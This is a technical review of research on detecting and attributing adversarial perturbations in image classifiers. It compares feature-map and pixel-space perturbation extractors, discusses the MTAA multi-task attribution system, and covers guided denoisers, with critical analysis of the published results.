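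log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here p_Z is the bell-curve density, and the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Training raises the density the model assigns to the training data, in the hope that unfamiliar inputs will get a low density.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, used a flow to recognise images from classes absent from the training data. They fed it 512 features from an encoder, which they trained together with the flow and a classifier. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, the AUROC was 95.0%, compared with 58.3% for an earlier method that applied a flow to raw images. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 79.3% and 52.0%. None of the tests involved adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues say they can't theoretically prove their explanation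 for the advantage of feature maps, though Guo and colleagues wrote that the study had "proved" that advantage.

Joint training is another difference from Guo and colleagues' setup, which starts from a pretrained network. When Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder first and then froze it, the F-score on CIFAR-10, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, fell from 0.865 to 0.791. The flow on raw images scored 0.673, so joint training explains only part of the gain. However, the older raw-image method also differs in design because it classifies images from the flow's output.

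In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained the same kind of flow on pixels and on features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The flow trained on pixels of celebrity faces had an AUROC of 6.3% for detecting photographs of house numbers, so it usually gave the house numbers a higher density than the faces. On features, the AUROC was 99.99%. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROC was 6.0% on pixels and 73.3% on features. The features had 1,792 dimensions and the images 3,072, a difference too small to explain the improvement.

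The failure on pixels has a cause that may not apply to perturbations. Each layer of such a flow adjusts some pixels using the others, and the density is high when the layer can predict the adjusted pixels well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the flows predicted them largely from neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which works as well for house numbers as for faces. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, leaves the objects in place and disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues drew a conceptual diagram in which the flow's high-density region includes all smooth, structured images but excludes noisy versions of the training images, though they didn't test this on attacks.

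Deep features may also be better for detecting unfamiliar classes than for detecting attacks. An image of an unknown object need not produce the features of a known class, but an attacker changes an image so that the network treats it as another class. If the attack succeeds fully, the features in the last layers may look like those of an ordinary image of that class.

There is less evidence on how well density models handle attacks themselves, and it is mixed. *CLIPure* (2025) compares the likelihoods that a strong diffusion model, a type of image generator, assigns to clean and adversarial images, and finds that they separate the two poorly in pixel space. It therefore favours the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on images and text together. But *InFlow* (Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues, 2021) reports that flows with an attention mechanism can reliably detect adversarial attacks,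 even without outliers in the training data. How well a density model handles attacks seems to depend on its design as well as its input.

A density model or autoencoder that learns only from clean data has to describe the content in full, so it should benefit when feature maps discard irrelevant content. In visual anomaly detection, which looks for images that depart from a normal set, researchers often recommend reconstructing a pretrained ResNet's feature maps instead of the images, according to *Boosting Fine-Grained Visual Anomaly Detection with Coarse-Knowledge-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024). A perturbation extractor trained on clean and attacked pairs can learn to ignore content, so it may gain less from using feature maps.

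### Detection at different depths

Harder and colleagues came closest to a direct test on attacks, although for detection and not extraction. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on Fourier features from successive groups of layers in VGG-16, starting with the image itself as layer 0. These are some of the AUROCs for the strength of each Fourier pattern:

| Layers | Number of features | DeepFool | BIM |
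|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 68,608 | 62.1% | 97.5% |
| 10–14 | 139,264 | 67.0% | 99.5% |
| 20–24 | 69,632 | 74.8% | 99.7% |
| 25–29 | 40,960 | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| 40–45 | 9,216 | 94.8% | 99.3% |

Depth made a large difference for DeepFool and almost none for BIM, which the classifier could already detect near the input. Part of the DeepFool gain may come from the falling number of features, since a linear classifier with 68,608 inputs and roughly 13,000 training examples overfits easily. But the classifier still scored 12.7 points higher on layers 20–24 than on layers 0–1, which have about as many features.

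The high scores in the last layers have another possible explanation. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes. Harder and colleagues compared such images only with clean ones that the network had classified correctly, and most of those probably lie further from a boundary. A detector on the last layers could therefore succeed by recognising images near a boundary. This would help detection, but it wouldn't show that the perturbation is easier to isolate in those layers.

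In an earlier experiment, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) found that the best depth for detecting a perturbation depended on the attack. For *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, they attached small, nearly identical detector networks at several depths of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The best position was a middle layer that still had the image's full spatial resolution for FGSM and the iterative attacks, and the deepest position for DeepFool. Wójcik and colleagues also found early layers most informative for FGSM and late ones for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, but they had no autoencoder on the image itself for comparison.

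Perturbations with a fixed budget are thus already easy to detect in pixels or early layers, while minimal ones become easier to detect in later layers. This fits the Gaussian model, in which further growth helps detection little once a perturbation is large relative to the content.

### A fair comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same extractor on pixels and on feature maps. Guo and colleagues tested their system with and without the extractor, which doesn't separate the benefit of using feature maps from the benefit of having an extractor.

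A fair test would give both extractors the same training pairs and the same number of adjustable parameters. It would also account for the pretrained network, which gives the feature-map version an advantage from ImageNet training. The experimenters could start the pixel version from pretrained weights too, or add a third version that receives feature maps but outputs δ in pixels. The third version would show whether any advantage comes from the input or from the prediction target.

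The two kinds of output also need a common scale, because an error in pixels and an error in activations have different units. If the pixel extractor estimates the perturbation as δ̂, the experimenters can convert this into an estimate of the feature-level perturbation:

φ(x′) − φ(x′ − δ̂)

They could then compare what fraction of the true feature-level perturbation each version recovers at each layer. For attribution, they could train two identical classifiers, one on each version's output, and test them on new images.

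The most informative variable to change would be the number of training pairs. If feature maps only make the information easier to find, a large enough pixel autoencoder should catch up as the number of pairs grows. If it overtakes the feature-map autoencoder, the network's layers have probably discarded something that identifies the attack. The experiment should include both PGD and DeepFool, since the detection results suggest that the answer may depend on the attack.

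## How does a feature-map extractor work, and how much does it help identify the attack?

Guo and colleagues built their perturbation extractor as part of a larger system, Multi-Task Adversarial Attribution (MTAA), which estimates the attack algorithm, the victim model and the attack's strength setting from a single adversarial image. The same five researchers published a conference version as *Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-task Learning* (2023). They also ran the system without the extractor. Including the extractor improved all three estimates, but other parts of the system account for most of the accuracy.

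### From feature map to perturbation

The extractor starts from a ResNet101 pretrained on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues use only its feature-extracting layers, so it outputs a feature map instead of a label. The autoencoder receives only the adversarial map z′, and the clean map z enters through the training loss given earlier. With its terms reordered, that loss is

average of ‖(z′ − z) − D(E(z′))‖²

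In this form, the training objective is an ordinary regression loss with the feature-level perturbation z′ − z as its target. Training pairs are easy to make because anyone who runs an attack has the original image.

The published layer sizes show how strongly the autoencoder compresses its input:

| Part | Operation | Height × width | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Feature map from the ResNet | 14 × 14 | 256 (implied) |
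| Encoder | 2 × 2 filters, stride 2 | 8 × 8 | 512 |
| Encoder | Max pooling, stride 2 | 4 × 4 | 512 |
| Encoder | 2 × 2 filters, stride 2 | 3 × 3 | 256 |
| Encoder | Max pooling, stride 1 | 2 × 2 | 256 |
| Decoder | 3 × 3 filters, stride 2 | 5 × 5 | 512 |
| Decoder | 5 × 5 filters, stride 2 | 11 × 11 | 256 |
| Decoder | 6 × 6 filters, stride 1 | 14 × 14 | 256 |

The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at a time. The first layer adds a border one position wide, which makes the map 16 × 16. Its 2 × 2 filter moves two positions at a time, so it fits eight times in each direction. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block. The decoder's sizes are consistent with transposed convolutions, which enlarge the map again by spreading each value over a patch of the output.

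The code has 1,024 numbers (2 × 2 × 256) and a 14 × 14 map with 256 channels has 50,176, so the compression is 49-fold. The autoencoder's input must have as many channels as its output, because the loss subtracts one from the other. But in a standard ResNet101, the 14 × 14 stage has 256 channels only inside its blocks and 1,024 at its output, according to the table of ResNet designs in *Deep Transfer Learning for Breast Cancer Classification* (2024). Guo and colleagues may have taken the map from inside a block or reduced it with an extra layer. If the autoencoder received 1,024 channels, the compression would be 196-fold.

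Either way, each of the code's four positions must represent about a quarter of the picture. The code can record which channels an attack disturbed and roughly where, but it is too small to hold details that vary independently across all 196 positions. This information may be enough to recognise an attack algorithm but not to remove the perturbation. Guo and colleagues don't report how closely their extractor's output matches the true perturbation.

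These sizes fit ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The MNIST version uses a ResNet50 instead, and a digit of 28 by 28 pixels would leave only 2 × 2 positions at the same stage. This version must therefore enlarge the digits, take its maps from an earlier layer or use a different autoencoder.

### What the extractor learns to output

Different clean images under different attacks can produce nearly the same feature map, so z′ doesn't fully determine the perturbation. The squared loss then favours the average of the possible perturbations, as noted earlier. To see why, take all the training cases with a given map z′. Let p be the true perturbation in each case, m the average of p over these cases, and g the extractor's single output for this map. Then

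average of ‖p − g‖² = average of ‖p − m‖² + ‖m − g‖²

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, 2(m − g) · average of (p − m), but it equals zero because m is the average of p. The extractor can reduce only the second term on the right, which is zero when g = m. The same holds for each possible map, so the ideal extractor always outputs the average perturbation consistent with the map it receives.

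*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in image restoration. Many sharp photographs fit the same low-resolution one, and a network trained with squared error outputs their average, which looks blurred. *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer* (2022) derives the result from a more general theorem that training on varying targets has the same optimum as training on each input's average target.

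Suppose one activation in the attacked map is 5. In three quarters of the training cases with that value, the attack raised it from 3, and in the rest, the attack lowered it from 7. The true perturbation is always +2 or −2, but the best output is the average, 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the two cases were equally common, the best output would be 0, as if there had been no attack.

The ideal output is also smaller than the perturbation, on average:

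average of ‖p‖² = average of ‖m‖² + average of ‖p − m‖²

In the example, this is 4 = 1 + 3. The output shrinks more as the map becomes more ambiguous. The Gaussian estimate in the previous section, which multiplied each attacked value by D/(D + S), is a special case.

Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error would resolve some of these ambiguities differently, because it gives the median rather than the mean. In the three-to-one example, the median is +2, a perturbation that does occur. Lehtinen and colleagues tested both losses on photographs overlaid with random text, and found that squared error shifted the restored pixels toward the average colour of the text, while absolute error gave the right colours. Neither loss helps much in an even split, where any value from −2 to +2 has the same absolute error.

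Other ambiguities would remain with any loss function, because different attacks can produce the same image. If the victim model is linear, the sign of its gradient is the same everywhere. PGD with enough steps then pushes each pixel value to the same limit that FGSM reaches in one step, and no extractor could tell the two results apart. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD produces a different pattern from FGSM.

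In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved a broader result for linear models. They describe an attacker by the model it believes is in use, the changes it can make, and the outcome it wants. For any observed attack and any choice of two of these, some choice of the third makes that attack optimal. In their experiments on linear models, they could reproduce the observed attacks almost perfectly and still learn little about the attacker.

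Nonlinear models were easier. Using many attacks on simulated data with polynomial models, Choi and colleagues recovered the attacker's capabilities and goal almost completely, but the attacker's model only partly. The score for the model was about 0.5 in 12 dimensions, where 0 means no better than a prior guess and 1 means exact knowledge. Increasing the number of attacks from 1,000 to 5,000 didn't help. MTAA has an easier task because it chooses the victim model from a list of five.

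Clean images are a separate problem because the loss covers only attacked images, so it doesn't train the extractor to output zero for clean ones. If a clean map resembles some attacked maps, the output that minimizes the loss is the average perturbation that would have produced it. If it resembles none of them, the loss doesn't determine the output at all.

Adding clean images to the training data, each with a target of zero, would change the ideal output to

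(1 − q) · m

where q is the probability that an input with this map is clean, and m is still the average over the attacked cases. For a map that is 90% likely to be clean, the output is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The length of the output would then carry some information about whether an attack took place. But a faint attack also has a small m, so a short output could mean either a faint attack or a probably clean image.

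### The other parts of MTAA

A second branch uses only the adversarial image, without a clean counterpart. The image passes through ResNet101 layers shared by all three tasks, then through two separate sets of final layers, one for the attack algorithm and strength and the other for the victim model. Guo and colleagues join the extractor's output to this branch's features and pass the result to two classifiers and a regression.

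Both branches start from the same image, so the extractor can only make information about the attack easier to use. It may help because its training signal is richer. The attribution labels give three facts about each training image, whereas the clean counterpart gives the extractor a target for each of the map's 50,176 values.

The classifiers are single layers, one with three possible attack algorithms and one with five victim models. For the strength, Guo and colleagues use a regression because ε and κ are continuous. A regression also treats a near miss as better than a wild one. Its estimate is

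v · τ + a · γ

where v holds the image's features, a holds the attack classifier's scores, and τ and γ are learned weights. The regression needs these scores because the same number means different things for different attacks. A strength of 50 means ε = 50/255 for FGSM and PGD, since the system multiplies ε by 255, but κ = 50 for Carlini–Wagner. In this linear formula the scores can only shift the estimate up or down. Any difference in how the features relate to strength under each attack has to come from the features themselves.

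Training combines three losses on very different scales. The classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they assign to the correct label. Random guessing among five victim models gives ln 5, or about 1.6. The strength regression uses squared error. Always guessing the average strength of the right attack gives about 2,500 on the settings Guo and colleagues used. If they simply added the losses, reducing the strength loss by less than 0.1% would lower the total as much as going from random guessing to complete certainty in the correct victim model.

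They solve this with a method from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. For a strength loss L₁ and classification losses L₂ and L₃, the combined loss is

L₁/(2σ₁²) + L₂/σ₂² + L₃/σ₃² + log σ₁ + log σ₂ + log σ₃

The network learns the three σ values together with its other parameters. A larger σ gives its task less weight, and the logarithm keeps σ from growing without limit. The first term comes from assuming that the errors in strength are normally distributed with standard deviation σ₁, which makes the negative log density L₁/(2σ₁²) + log σ₁ plus a constant. The classification terms use an approximation that is exact only when σ is 1.

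For a given L₁, the combined loss is lowest when σ₁² = L₁. The strength task then contributes ½ log L₁ plus a constant, and the other two tasks contribute the same terms in L₂ and L₃. Halving any of the three losses therefore lowers the combined loss by the same amount, whatever units that loss is in. Kendall and colleagues developed the method for networks that label objects in a photograph and estimate their depth, where the best weights depended on whether depth was in metres or millimetres. With learned weights, one network outperformed separate networks trained for each task.

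### Why one label per combination works poorly

Guo and colleagues tested three attacks on five victim models: Inception v3, ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19. They ran FGSM and PGD at 20 values of ε each, from 10/255 to 200/255, and Carlini–Wagner at 20 values of κ, from 5 to 100. PGD took 100 steps of 10/255, and Carlini–Wagner took 500 steps. For both MNIST and ImageNet, the counts they give add up to 48,000 adversarial images for training and 6,000 for testing.

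Most of these perturbations are easy to see. Only the smallest ε is below 16/255, the limit Kurakin and colleagues used for slight noise. At ε = 100/255, FGSM changes every pixel value by 39% of the full brightness range, unless the value reaches black or white first. The results are averages over all 20 strengths, so they give little information about faint attacks.

The 54,000 adversarial ImageNet images also came from a validation set of only 50,000 photographs, so some photographs must have been used more than once. Guo and colleagues don't say whether any appeared in both training and testing.

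Before building MTAA, they tried an ordinary classifier with 15 labels, one for each pair of attack and victim model. Using a ResNet101, it reached 97.90% on ImageNet according to their table, though their text gives 95.78%. It was weakest on VGG19, at 95.17%, and a two-dimensional plot of its outputs showed some overlap between VGG19 and the very similar VGG16.

Adding the 20 strengths made 300 labels, and average accuracy fell to 61.22% on ImageNet and 64.15% on MNIST. That is far above the 0.33% expected from guessing, but the attacks differed greatly:

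| Attack | MNIST, 300 labels | ImageNet, 300 labels |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.85% | 94.15% |
| PGD | 80.90% | 63.45% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 12.70% | 26.05% |

FGSM changes pixels by a uniform step of ε, so ε can be read directly from the perturbation. PGD's changes can be smaller than ε, and Carlini–Wagner's setting controls confidence rather than the size of the perturbation. A classifier that always recognised the attack and victim model but guessed the strength would score 5%, so 12.70% on MNIST is not much better than guessing.

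Guo and colleagues attribute the poor result to a "combination explosion", in which every new attack or victim model multiplies the number of labels. Their own experiments suggest that the number of labels was a smaller problem than the difficulty of recognising strength. They trained further classifiers on two attacks and three victim models at a time, which makes 120 labels. For comparison, the middle column below averages the 300-label classifier's accuracy over the same attacks and victim models on ImageNet:

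| Attacks and victim models | 300-label classifier | 120-label classifier |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD; Inception v3, ResNet18, VGG16 | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| FGSM and PGD; Inception v3, ResNet50, VGG19 | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| FGSM and Carlini–Wagner; Inception v3, ResNet18, VGG16 | 58.8% | 62.3% |
| PGD and Carlini–Wagner; Inception v3, ResNet50, VGG19 | 45.9% | 48.0% |

Removing 180 labels raised the score by only two to four points. The choice of attacks mattered much more. The 120-label classifier for PGD and Carlini–Wagner scored well below the 300-label classifier's overall 61%. Combining labels still has a drawback, since each of the 300 labels had only 160 training images, compared with 3,200 for each of the 15 labels.

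### MTAA's results

On ImageNet, MTAA identified the attack algorithm in 99.78% of cases and the victim model in 97.84%, and its estimates of attack strength had a root-mean-square error of 6.79. On MNIST, the results were 100%, 99.88% and 6.04. An error of 6.79 is small compared with the error of roughly 50 from always guessing a known attack's average strength. But it is more than half the gap of 10 between neighbouring ε settings, and larger than the gap of 5 between neighbouring κ values.

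The strength error combines two kinds of units, and Guo and colleagues don't break it down by attack. Tests on smaller sets of attacks suggest that κ was harder to estimate. On ImageNet, the error was about 6.0 for both sets that contained only FGSM and PGD, but 7.76 and 8.01 for the two that included Carlini–Wagner, even though κ covers only half the range.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 61% of the 300-label classifier, which had to get all three answers exactly right. If MTAA's strength errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.79, rounding each estimate to the nearest setting would give the right strength for about 54% of FGSM and PGD images and 29% of Carlini–Wagner images, or 45% overall. The true figure could be higher, because a few large errors can dominate a root-mean-square error. But the published results don't show that MTAA identifies the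 exact setting more often than the single classifier.

A fairer baseline is a separate ResNet101 for each task. These networks reached 98.68% for the attack algorithm, 94.72% for the victim model and an error of 7.33 for strength. MTAA did better on all three tasks with fewer parameters, 108 million compared with 128 million for the three networks combined.

### What the extractor adds

Guo and colleagues added MTAA's components one at a time in an ablation study. On ImageNet the results were:

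| Version | Attack algorithm | Victim model | Strength error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, losses simply added | 98.12% | 70.82% | 8.70 |
| With uncertainty-weighted loss | 99.30% | 95.98% | 7.90 |
| With separate final layers | 99.48% | 96.10% | 7.81 |
| With ResNet101 instead of ResNet50 | 99.61% | 97.13% | 7.25 |
| With perturbation extractor | 99.78% | 97.84% | 6.79 |

The weighted loss made by far the largest difference, raising accuracy at identifying the victim model by 25 points. This is expected from the scales of the losses, since the strength-regression loss dominates the victim-model classification loss in a simple sum.

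The extractor raised accuracy in identifying the victim model by 0.71 points, which removed about a quarter of the remaining errors. On a test set of 6,000 images, errors would fall from about 172 to 130 for the victim model and from about 23 to 13 for the attack algorithm. Replacing ResNet50 with ResNet101 helped by a similar amount. It also removed about a quarter of the victim-model errors, and it lowered the strength error by 0.56, compared with 0.46 for the extractor.

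The extractor reduced the error in estimating attack strength only slightly, but that reduction made up 85% of MTAA's advantage over the separate ResNet101. The error was 7.33 for the separate network, 7.25 for MTAA without the extractor and 6.79 for MTAA with it. The pattern on MNIST was almost the same, with errors of 6.46, 6.42 and 6.04 respectively.

On MNIST, the extractor also raised accuracy at identifying the victim model from 99.26% to 99.88%, removing more than four fifths of the errors. Without the extractor, MTAA did slightly worse at this task than a separate network, which scored 99.81%. The extractor improved every result on both datasets, though attack accuracy on MNIST was already 99.94% without it and rose only to 100%.

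The ImageNet result for victim models is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test images. Even if the two versions made their errors on entirely different images, the difference between 172 and 130 errors would be about two and a half standard deviations. The evidence for the attack algorithm is weaker, because a difference of ten images could be under two standard deviations.

Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. The same network can reach a different accuracy if its random starting weights or the order of its training images change. Guo and colleagues report one result for each version, without repeated runs, so they give no estimate of this variation. Six comparisons in the same direction make luck less likely, but the three tasks on each dataset share one trained network, so only two comparisons are independent.

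The study also doesn't show why the extractor helps. The extractor adds a lot of capacity as well as a new training target. With 256 input channels, the published layer sizes imply about 7.9 million weights. Training the same autoencoder only on the attribution labels would be a useful control. If it did equally well, the extra layers would explain the gain, and predicting the perturbation would be unnecessary. Training another version to rebuild z′ would show whether any additional description of the feature map is enough. The study also doesn't include a pixel-based extractor for comparison, so the gain can't be credited to the use of feature maps.

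Guo and colleagues added the extractor only to the strongest version of their network. A weaker version might gain more from it, because it has more errors to correct, or less, if its classifiers can't use the extra input. They also don't report the gain at each attack strength. An average over mostly visible attacks could hide whether the extractor helps a lot or not at all with faint ones.

### Adding clean images

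All of these tests assume that the image is already known to be adversarial. In practice, a detector placed before MTAA would sometimes pass clean images to it by mistake, so Guo and colleagues also ran a test that included clean images. They added "clean" as a fourth attack label and a sixth victim-model label, and set the strength of clean images to zero.

| ImageNet | Attack algorithm | Victim model | Strength error |
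|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, attacks only | 98.68% | 94.72% | 7.33 |
| Separate networks, clean images added | 97.58% | 94.45% | 11.23 |
| MTAA, attacks only | 99.78% | 97.84% | 6.79 |
| MTAA, clean images added | 99.81% | 96.41% | 7.21 |

The separate strength network worsened most, with its error rising from 7.33 to 11.23 (the paper's text gives the earlier figure as 8.05). It has to learn to output zero for clean images without a classifier's help, while MTAA's regression also receives the attack classifier's scores, including the one for "clean". If the classifier recognises a clean image, that score can pull the strength estimate toward zero. On MNIST the clean images made little difference, and MTAA reached 100%, 99.98% and a strength error of 6.51.

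MTAA's attack accuracy of 99.81% isn't enough to work out how often it mistakes a clean image for an attack, because that also depends on how many of the test images were clean. If every error was a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be 0.76% if a quarter of the images were clean. It could be as high as 3% if only one in sixteen were clean, which would be the proportion if there were as many clean images as images for each pair of attack and victim model. The test was also fairly easy for a detector, since no FGSM or PGD image had an ε below 10/255 and every Carlini–Wagner attack aimed for a confidence margin of at least 5.

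### A hierarchical successor

Two years later, researchers from the same university, including one of MTAA's creators, returned to the problem of the growing number of possible labels. *Multi-task adversarial attribution method based on hierarchical structure* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges attack algorithms and victim models in levels, from broad groups to specific members. The system predicts the labels at all levels together and learns which labels at adjacent levels belong together.

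A flat classifier that confuses VGG16 with VGG19 gives a wrong answer, but one with a level for network families could still correctly report "VGG", which is enough for a defender who only needs the family. The links between levels can also rule out inconsistent answers, such as the VGG family together with ResNet50. Sun and colleagues report better attribution than other methods on several datasets. That gain comes from organising the labels, so it doesn't show whether an extractor works better on feature maps than on pixels.

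## How do extractors that work on the image itself compare?

Several research groups estimate the perturbation in pixels instead, and use feature maps only in the training loss, if at all. A pixel estimate is more practical because subtracting it from the attacked image gives an image that any classifier can take as input, whereas a feature-level estimate fits only the layer it was trained on.

### A denoiser guided by feature maps

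Liao and colleagues began with an ordinary denoising autoencoder, trained to make its output match the clean image pixel by pixel. Its narrow code lost so much detail that Inception v3 classified clean photographs much less accurately. They then switched to a U-Net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry each encoder layer's output straight to the decoder layer of the same resolution, so fine detail can bypass the code. Their U-Net outputs only an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation, and subtracting it gives the cleaned image:

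x̂ = x′ − δ̂

A U-Net trained with a pixel loss removed most of the pixel error but did not restore the classifier's accuracy. For attacks of up to 16/255 on Inception v3, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, yet accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. The layer-by-layer measurements described earlier show that the classifier amplified the remaining error. The U-Net also introduced an error of 0.0150 when it processed clean images, which hardly affected their classification. Much of the 0.0164 may therefore be lost photographic detail, which does little harm, while a small remnant of the perturbation causes the misclassifications. The pixel loss does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

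Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and replaced the loss with

‖φ_L(x̂) − φ_L(x)‖

where φ_L is a late layer of the classifier, whose own weights stay fixed. They called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser. One version compares the last convolutional feature maps, and another compares the logits, which are the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A third version uses the ordinary classification loss and needs correct labels.

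In the linear approximation from earlier, a leftover error e gives a pixel loss of ‖e‖ and a guided loss of about ‖A_L ⋯ A₁e‖. The guided loss weights each direction by how much the classifier stretches it. In the three-layer example, an error of length 1 gives a guided loss of 27 along the stretched direction and 0.125 along any other, so training with this loss concentrates on the errors that most affect the classifier's output.

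The table shows accuracy on ImageNet. The attacks are FGSM and a four-step version of it, computed either on the defended network or on Inception v4, which was not used in training.

| Defence | Clean | Inception v3, 4/255 | Inception v3, 16/255 | Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
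| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

Liao and colleagues trained the guided denoiser on 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 photographs, while the adversarially trained network had used all 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs. A denoiser guided by Inception v3 also worked for a ResNet, raising its accuracy on the 16/255 attacks from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% from a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. When 250 of the 1,000 classes were missing from the denoiser's training, accuracy on those classes was still 65.7%. But the attacker in all these tests knew the classifier and not the denoiser, and later attackers who knew of the denoiser defeated it.

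The guided denoiser's output is a poor estimate of the perturbation, which fits the extra pixel noise noted earlier. When Liao and colleagues plotted the estimated perturbation against the true one, the two were strongly correlated, but the points were widely scattered and the fitted slope was above 1. They concluded that the denoiser removes some of the perturbation and also adds a helpful one of its own. That addition can help a classifier, but it would contaminate the estimate for an investigator trying to identify the attack.

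The method's best-known success came in a contest that Google Brain organised for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes how teams submitted attacks and defences, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 secret images. Liao and colleagues entered four classifiers, each with its own denoiser trained on the last feature maps, and averaged their logits. Their entry came first of 107 teams, with a normalised score of 0.953 against 0.924 for the runner-up. It faced 156 attacks by independent teams, a harder test than most inventors give their own defences, but the attackers had no access to the defence.

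*Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) combines the two kinds of loss. An autoencoder with a code of 32 numbers cleans a greyscale image, and its loss adds the pixel difference to the differences in three feature maps of a VGG-16, which was trained on ImageNet and is separate from the network under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 43.6% under FGSM and 38.5% under PGD, compared with 48.9% and 42.2% for the guided denoiser. A generic network can therefore provide some guidance, and the small code may explain part of the gap. The published tables give identical accuracies for the undefended network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the figures for at least one dataset are probably a copying error.

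### Identifying the attack without an extractor

Cleaning an image does not show how the attack was made. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed that question in a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* cites the programme's call for proposals in stating its own aim, which is to recover the tools and processes behind an attack.

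One of the three systems in that work is a useful baseline because it is an ordinary ResNet50 that receives the attacked image with no extractor or filter. It classifies images under 13 labels, one for clean images and 12 for six settings of FGSM and PGD on each of two victim models, VGG16 and ResNet50. Its accuracy was 92.8%.

The other two systems process the image first. One applies a Laplacian filter, which replaces each pixel with its difference from its neighbours, suppressing smooth content. The other counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs in adjacent pixels, which discards the position of every pair. Both methods raised the network's score for distinguishing clean, FGSM and PGD images, from 0.919 to 0.961 and 0.978 respectively, but lowered its score for recognising the victim model, from 0.925 to 0.834 and 0.865. With pair counts, the network attributed about three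 quarters of the faintest FGSM attacks on VGG16 to ResNet50.

The attack algorithm leaves a trace in local pixel statistics, while the victim model's trace depends more on how the perturbation is arranged across the image. An extractor that smooths or simplifies the perturbation could therefore lose the victim model's trace but keep the attack algorithm's.

The systems had less success estimating the number of PGD steps, which was 8, 12 or 16. Their root-mean-square errors ranged from 3.4 to 4.2. If the three settings were equally common, always answering 12 would give an error of 3.3.

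### Subtracting a reconstruction

*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) puts an extractor in front of the attack classifier. A reconstruction network G takes the attacked image x′ and estimates the clean one. G has no skip connection from its input to its output, because one could carry the perturbation into the reconstruction. The residual, x′ − G(x′), serves as the estimate of the perturbation δ. A ResNet18 then takes the residual and the attacked image and classifies the attack.

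Souri and colleagues train both networks together on a weighted sum of four losses:

| Loss | What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack classification | Naming the right attack | 1 |
| Image reconstruction | Matching the clean image's pixels | 0.01 |
| Feature reconstruction | Matching its feature maps in a pretrained VGG16 | 0.1 |
| Image classification | Keeping the label the clean image had | 1 |

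The attack-classification loss also trains G, so the residual can differ from the true perturbation wherever that makes the attack easier to classify.

They tested five attacks (PGD, DeepFool, two versions of Carlini–Wagner and a small adversarial patch) and a clean class, on four victim models. For comparison, they trained the classifier on the attacked image alone, and on the image together with the true perturbation:

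| Input to the attack classifier | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 57.5% | 59.4% |
| Image and residual | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |

The residual was as useful as the perturbation itself on CIFAR-10 but less useful on Tiny ImageNet, where the reconstructions were also worse. A ResNet50 correctly classified 90.9% of the reconstructed PGD images on CIFAR-10, three points below its accuracy on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, it correctly classified 37.8% of the reconstructed images, compared with 65.1% of the clean ones.

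The network given only the attacked image is a suspiciously weak baseline, which makes the gain over it look very large. It recognised 73.5% of PGD images but only 12.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which is worse than guessing among six classes. Harder and colleagues separated clean CIFAR-10 images from PGD images of similar strength almost perfectly with a linear classifier on Fourier features. The pixels evidently contained the information needed to tell them apart, and a better-trained network might have found much more of it without an extractor.

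Souri and colleagues also removed losses one at a time. With only the attack-classification and pixel losses, accuracy was already 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.9% on Tiny ImageNet. Adding the feature loss raised it to 92.6% and 82.7%, and adding the image-classification loss instead raised it to 93.5% and 83.7%. Using feature maps in the loss therefore helped, but far less than it did for Liao and colleagues, probably because the two methods have different purposes. A denoiser has to remove the few errors that the classifier amplifies, whereas an attack can be recognised from whatever part of the pattern survives.

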